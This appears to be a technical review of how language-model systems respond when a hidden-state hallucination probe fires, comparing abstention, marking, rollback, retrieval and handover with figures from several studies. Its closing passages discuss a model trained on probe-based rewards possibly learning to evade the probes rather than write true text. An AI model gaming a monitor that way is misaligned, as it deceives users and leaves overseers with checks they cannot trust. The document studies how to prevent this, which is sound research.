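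A developer could calibrate a gate that uses a hidden-state probe in the same way, by running the gate with all its rollbacks and checking the final answers. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the developer would need 149 delivered answers with no errors, or 500 with at most four, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of delivered answers are wrong. Changing the threshold, the model or the rollback rule would require a new calibration.

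## What a system can do when the gate fires

The gate flags a suspicious token but doesn't supply the correct one. If only two answers are possible, the system can switch to the other. In free text, the system's options differ in what they require and in how they affect correct statements flagged by mistake.

| Action | What it needs besides the gate | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A way to hold back text already written | The user loses a correct answer |
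| Mark the span | A display that can show doubt | The user doubts a correct statement |
| Remove the span | The boundaries of the span | The answer loses a correct detail |
| Roll back and write again | A restart point and some change in how the model continues | A correct passage may become wrong |
| Retrieve evidence | A search index and a query | A delay, and perhaps irrelevant text in the prompt |
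| Hand over to a larger model | A second model that knows more | Extra computation |

### Abstaining

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their probe with adapters, trained with the KL penalty, scored every token as the model wrote it. As soon as a score exceeded the threshold, the system stopped and replied with a phrase such as "I don't know".

Without the gate, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempted about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those attempts were correct. With every model the team tested, stricter thresholds left fewer but more accurate answers. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the team calls impractical for users who expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

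Out of 1,000 questions, the model without a gate would attempt 800, with fewer than 240 correct answers and more than 560 wrong ones. A gate that blocked half of the correct answers would leave fewer than 120. If it also blocked 90% of the wrong answers, about 56 of those would remain, so at best two thirds of the delivered answers would be correct. That may be acceptable for a medical reference tool that can pass the other questions to a person, but hardly for a general assistant.

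SimpleQA is also a favourable case because each answer is short and contains one fact. In a long answer, the same rule would discard every correct paragraph because of one suspicious date. The system would also have to hold back the whole text until the model finished, or withdraw sentences that the user had already read.

### Marking or removing the span

Marking suspect text is the least disruptive response because it leaves the text itself unchanged, so the probe keeps receiving the kind of text it was trained on. In an example from a legal answer, Obeso and colleagues shade each token according to its score and leave scores below 0.4 unshaded, and the reader decides what to check. The main drawback is the demand on the reader's attention. When errors are rare, more than half of the marks can be on correct text, and readers may soon ignore them.

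Removing text requires more care with grammar. Deleting "1876" from "born in Warsaw in 1876" leaves a stray "in", so the system has to delete the whole phrase or have a model rewrite the sentence. For a false relation, removal can be easier than correction because the system doesn't have to identify which part is wrong. For example, the claim that Marie Curie won "the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is false, but deleting either "1903" or "in Chemistry" makes it true.

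A developer also has to decide whether to delete the words only from the display or from the model's input too. If "Paris" disappears from the screen but stays in the input, the model may still describe a Parisian childhood.

### Rolling back

Rollback deletes recent tokens and lets the model generate again from an earlier point. That point should usually come before the token that triggered the alarm, because the probe may not react until the last token of an error, such as a wrong date.

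Returning to an earlier point takes little computation because the model stores its intermediate results for every token it has processed. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses this in a model that describes images. When a verifier flags a noun, the system deletes the stored results from that noun onward, blocks the noun and its synonyms, and continues from there. Without the block, a model that always picks the most probable token would write the same noun again. A single threshold determines how often the system goes back, and a stricter threshold removes more hallucinated objects but also more real ones.

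Blocking a word is less useful for correcting facts, because a model that wrongly says Curie was born in Paris may write "Lyon" if "Paris" is blocked. Other systems change how the model chooses its tokens. *HALMES* (2026), also for models that read images, uses contrastive decoding, which compares the normal run with an altered one and suppresses tokens associated with hallucination. Doing this at every step can damage correct output, so *HALMES* does so only when a detector finds a suspicious segment.

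### The knowing-saying gap

Rollback assumes that the flagged text is the reason the answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested this assumption with 500 template-generated arithmetic problems of two to four steps, and with corrupted versions that replaced one step with a wrong one. Some corrupted steps used the wrong operation, such as adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them. The other error types were a result too large by one, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage p replaced by 100 − p.

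The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one Qwen model with and without its reasoning mode. For the main test, the team gave each model the same problem once with a correct first step and once with a corrupted one, and trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart. They then tested whether the probe's score also predicted "failure", meaning that the model answered correctly with the correct step and incorrectly with the corrupted one.

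| Model | AUROC for the corrupted step | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 4B, reasoning mode | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The detection result changed by at most 0.003 when the team tested the probe only on problems absent from its training data. When they left one type of error out of training, the AUROC on that type was still above 0.91. The models' own statements were far less informative. The standard models never produced statements of doubt unprompted. When the team asked for a confidence rating, the ratings took two extreme values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

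The failure result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each standard model produced 258 outputs under three conditions, which suggests 86 problems per condition. With a correct first step, the models solved only 23–31% of them (13% in reasoning mode), so at most 27 problems could count as failures. The standard error of the AUROC is therefore about 0.07 or more, and the test could have missed a weak signal. The "non-failures" also include problems that the model got wrong in both versions. The probe was trained to separate corrupted steps from correct ones, which would do little to help it distinguish one corrupted problem from another. A probe trained directly on failure might do better.

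Even so, the result matters for a gate because a probe can correctly detect an error in an earlier step without indicating whether intervening will help.

### Three responses to the same alarm

Goel and colleagues then used the probe as a live monitor, with up to three interventions per problem. They compared three responses:

- Reprompt. The system adds a fixed instruction to recheck the work.
- Replace the prior step. The model rewrites the previous step, and the system substitutes the new version.
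- Branch and pick. The model writes four versions of the current step at different levels of randomness, and the system keeps the one with the lowest error score.

Adding up the published counts for Qwen 2.5 on 65 corrupted problems gives these totals:

| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Correct answers broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the prior step | 21 | 16 | +5 |
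| Branch and pick | 4 | 1 | +3 |

On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, branch and pick rescued four answers and broke none. The team emphasises this low risk, which matters more than the net gain to a user who would otherwise have received a correct answer. But if rescues and breaks were equally likely, four rescues out of four changes would occur one time in 16. Branch and pick also increased the compute needed for generation about tenfold. Choosing one of the four versions at random would be a useful comparison, because the rescues may come from the new attempts rather than the probe's choice.

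Replacing the step helped with some types of error and hurt with others. It rescued seven answers and broke one among 16 problems with a wrong unit, but rescued two and broke four among 11 with a wrong percentage. With only 9 to 16 problems per type, these differences may not appear in a larger test. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response by error type, which would require a classifier that they don't yet have. The paper also contradicts itself about reprompting, which breaks about as many answers as it rescues according to the abstract but changed none in the results.

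The probe fired on 96–100% of the corrupted problems before the step was replaced and on only 32–39% afterwards, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. The new step may often have been correct, since these models fail most of the problems even with a correct first step. Whether or not it was, the drop in the error score did not mean that the final answer was right.

A program inserted all of these errors. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, because the model assigned the wrong step a high probability. They may also be harder to repair, since the same model has to write the new version.

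### Rollback with a program to run

Code is a better test of rollback because a system can run it. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a program after each new line. It looks for syntax errors and repeated text, and runs the public tests that come with the task. The system uses these checks to decide when to roll back, and uses the model's uncertainty only to help decide how far.

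After a failed check, the system first returns to the line named in the error message. If that location is invalid, or if the program fails there more than twice in a row, it returns instead to the line with the highest token entropy. It also multiplies the weight of the failed continuation by 0.9, which makes the model slightly less likely to repeat it. The entropy comes from the output probabilities, so the study doesn't test hidden states.

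In one comparison, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model could use up to 1,536 tokens per task under each of three strategies. HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks, and CodeForces2305 contains 90 competition problems.

| Strategy | HumanEval solved | Average tokens | Average rollbacks | CodeForces2305 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | 23.2% | 1,224 | – | 2.2% |
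| Return to the reported error line | 32.3% | 935 | 72 | 2.2% |
| Error line first, then highest entropy | 41.5% | 644 | 13 | 4.4% |

Judging by the number of rollbacks, entropy seems to help because a program often fails some lines after the actual mistake. A system that returns only to the reported line keeps rewriting code that didn't cause the failure. Using entropy as well lets it go back further.

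In a separate experiment on HumanEval, the explicit checks contributed more than uncertainty did. The model alone solved 23% of the tasks. Rollback guided by uncertainty alone raised this to 27%, and rollback based on error messages raised it to 33%. Adding entropy to the error messages raised it to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the competition results differ by two problems, so the size of the entropy effect is uncertain.

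Wu and colleagues also checked how close the rollback positions selected by entropy were to the actual errors. On HumanEval, there were 1,346 such positions, but only 226 could be compared with a reported error line. Of those, 86% were within three lines. This test is fairly easy to pass because many HumanEval solutions are only a few lines long. Mean entropy was highest for broken syntax (1.85) and much lower for errors such as an invalid value (0.70). Ordinary factual errors are grammatical too, so entropy may be a poor guide to where they begin.

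If the gate fires at Curie's birth year in a biography, the model can write another year, but the system has no quick way to check it, as it could check code with a compiler. It has to rely on the same probe again or look for outside evidence.

### Correcting the text as it grows

The most complete system of this kind comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built it for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using the LongFact++ questions. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends. A second probe uses the hidden states across the claim to estimate the probability that it is false. Both probes use attention to combine information from several tokens.

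When the second probe's output exceeds 0.7, the system asks the model, in a separate prompt, whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim. If the model retracts or corrects it, the system inserts the new sentence directly after the error and generation continues. A typical insertion begins "actually, let me check that" and then gives the correction. The false words stay in the text, so the reader sees both the error and the new sentence.

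When the system asked the original model once about each flagged claim, without inserting the results, the model corrected only about 4% of the false claims and properly retracted only about 13%. The team therefore trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward. Two further probes supplied the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions. For the best results, the trained model also wrote 32 responses to each alarm. The system chose the most common action among them and kept the response with the highest probe score.

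The published averages allow a rough account of a single long answer:

| Per answer | Original model | Trained model with inserted corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 63.6 | 59.1 |
| False claims written | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| False claims caught | – | 5.4 |
| False claims corrected or retracted | – | 3.1 |
| Correct claims flagged and changed | – | 0.9 |
| Errors left | 17.5 | 7.4 |

The last row is 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9, a reduction of 58%. Only 13 percentage points come from repairing the flagged claims. Another 10 come from the training, which made the model hallucinate less even without a gate. The remaining 35 come from the model writing fewer false claims in the rest of the answer after a few corrections were inserted in its text. Inserting corrections at random places would show how much of this effect depends on the probe finding real errors.

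Even without training, the original model reached a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted sentences. For the trained model, writing 32 responses per alarm adds little over writing one, which gives a reduction of about 57% based on the published counts. With roughly six alarms per answer, 32 responses per alarm means about 200 extra passages, so a single response seems better for most uses.

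The gate had a recall of 56%, and 85% of its alarms were correct. It flagged an average of 0.9 of the roughly 50 correct claims in each answer, a false positive rate of about 2%. Obeso and colleagues reported their recall at a looser false positive rate of 10%, but the labels and models differ, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Training also removed a safeguard. When the gate flagged a correct claim, the original model left it intact in about 37% of cases, but the trained model almost never did. The model received no reward for maintaining a claim and up to 0.95 for a good correction, so it learned to change whatever the gate flagged. Almost every false alarm now damages a correct statement. The harm is small here, at 0.9 cases per answer, but it would grow quickly with a looser threshold.

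Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the training data and also judged the final results, so the probes may have learned to match its judgments as well as to find errors. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Retrieving evidence

A model that lacks a fact can't supply it by trying again, but a system can search for evidence when the gate fires and add what it finds to the model's input. This idea is older than most of the probes above. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports that FLARE starts a search when a token's probability falls too low, while DRAGIN decides when to search using the entropy of the model's attention, which requires access to the model's internal states.

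Newer systems use hidden states more directly. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists CtrlA, UAR and SEAKR, which all treat the model's internal states as a better guide to its confidence than the text it writes. The survey also describes a move away from separate triggers, as in Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to search and what to search for. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* instead measures uncertainty between the steps of a long chain of reasoning, without such training.

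If the system responds to the gate by searching for evidence, it needs a suitable query. If the gate fires at "Paris" in "Marie Curie was born in Paris", a search for the whole sentence may return pages about her life in Paris. A better query would be about her birthplace and leave out "Paris". At the start of a sentence, there may not be enough text to form any query. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore waits for a number of tokens after the trigger and then has a small language model write the query, which is specific when confidence is high and broader when it is low.

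This waiting conflicts with early intervention, since the model may write more false text before the evidence arrives. The search also takes time, and the model has to process the retrieved passages. If the passages are relevant, a false alarm adds only this work, but irrelevant passages can lead the model away from a correct answer. Some confident false beliefs persist even when the relevant source is in the model's context.

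### Handing over to a larger model

When the gate fires, the system can also switch to a stronger model for the difficult tokens, while a small model writes the rest. Researchers developed this routing mainly to save computation, but deciding when to switch models is similar to deciding when an error gate should fire.

*R2R* (2025) decides at every token whether a large model should take over from a small one. Its router takes the small model's last hidden state, its 100 highest logits and the embedding of the token it has chosen. A six-layer network turns these into a number between 0 and 1, which the router compares with a threshold to make the decision.

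Training labels for a router differ from error labels because a router should ideally learn where a handover makes a difference. An error probe would flag every wrong token, including those that the large model would also get wrong. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) describes the labels for CITER, another token-level router. The label favours the small model if it writes the correct token, and the large model if only the large model does. If neither does, CITER has the models complete the whole response to decide the label.

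*GlimpRouter* (2026) chooses between a small and a large model at each reasoning step. The small model writes only the first token, and if its entropy is high, the large model writes the whole step. On AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, this improved accuracy by 10.7% and reduced waiting time by 25.9% compared with the large model alone. The gain in speed is probably the more reliable finding, because AIME25 has few problems and it's surprising that a mixed system would be more accurate than the stronger model alone.

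False alarms do the least harm when the response is a handover. If the gate flags a correct "Warsaw", the larger model will most likely write "Warsaw" too, and the user loses only a little time. The disadvantage is having to run two models. The larger model must process all the text it hasn't seen yet before it can write its first token, and frequent switching can cancel out the savings. *TokenRouter* (2026) is a serving system built for this kind of workload. A handover isn't an option for developers who already use the strongest available model.

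### Repeated attempts and the probe's blind spots

When a system retries until the gate is silent, it selects text that the probe accepts, and this includes errors that the probe can't see. Let e be the probability that a new attempt is wrong, r the recall of the gate and f its false positive rate. If all attempts are independent, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

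Take a difficult question on which 80% of attempts are wrong, with a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 10%. Per attempt, the gate accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 and a correct one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. So 55% of the accepted answers are wrong. Here is what happens to 100 such questions:

| System | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | No answer |
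|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Abstain when the gate fires | 18 | 22 | 60 |
| Retry until the gate is silent | 45 | 55 | 0 |

Compared with abstaining, retrying more than doubles the number of both correct and wrong answers. If the model doesn't know the answer, e is 1, and every answer the gate accepts is false. The chance that at least one false answer passes is 1 − 0.72⁴ = 73% with four attempts and over 99% with 16. The system must therefore limit retries and abstain when it reaches the limit.

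Picking the lowest score among several candidates has the same weakness. If all four candidates are wrong, the system chooses the one whose error the probe detects least, which isn't necessarily the least wrong. The probe may miss an error perhaps because the wording is vague or the mistake is a common misconception. Adding more candidates makes this worse when the correct answer isn't among them, although it helps when it is.

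Experiments by Prasad and colleagues show that selection by probe can still be useful. They had the untrained model write up to 256 responses to each alarm. When the probe graded the responses, increasing their number from 1 to 256 raised the share of caught false claims that the model corrected or properly retracted from 17% to 34%. When the model graded its own responses, the share reached only 22%. Gemini judged these results independently of the probe's score, so the gain doesn't come merely from choosing responses that score well on the probe. But the same increase in responses reduced the share of wrongly flagged claims that the model left intact from 37% to under 1%. This happened under both grading methods, so the cause is probably the vote on the action rather than the probe.

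### Text that the probe has never seen

Interventions also change the probe's input. Most probes are trained on uninterrupted answers, but after a rollback, an inserted correction or a retrieved passage, the model continues from a different kind of text, which changes its hidden states. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes earlier work in which token-level probes lost much of their accuracy when tested on a different task from the one used in training. An intervention is a smaller change than a new task, but it occurs at the point where the system depends on the probe's score.

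In an early version of Prasad and colleagues' system, the probe sometimes fired again immediately after an inserted correction, which led to another correction and so on until the answer was useless. They began adding line breaks after each insertion, and the loops stopped. The system also skips inserted sentences when it scans for errors, which prevents some loops but leaves false corrections unchecked.

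A different failure remains in about 3% of answers. In one, a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. After an earlier correction, the model inserted a retraction saying it was not familiar with any such case. It then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written. The false retraction had become part of the input and contradicted the question. Prasad and colleagues expect that a better base model and training on answers with inserted corrections would solve the problem, but they haven't tested either.

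The risk is greater during training. A model rewarded for a low error score may learn to write text that the probe doesn't flag instead of text that is true. Prasad and colleagues took two precautions. They computed the reward with probes that read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could lower its score only by changing its text. They also kept the probes that find errors out of the reward.

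The evidence for these precautions is encouraging. After training, the reward probes selected equally good responses whether they were applied to the frozen copy or the trained model, so a deployed system doesn't need to keep both. Fact-checking by Gemini with web search confirmed that the trained model wrote fewer false claims, and without insertions the number of claims per answer hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 steps and caution that longer training could still teach the model to evade the probes.

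In an earlier version of the project, the team used the model's own written judgments as the reward. The model hallucinated more after training, which the team attributes to the judge's poor ability to tell good responses from bad ones. A weak signal that does little harm when displayed can make a model worse when used as a training reward.
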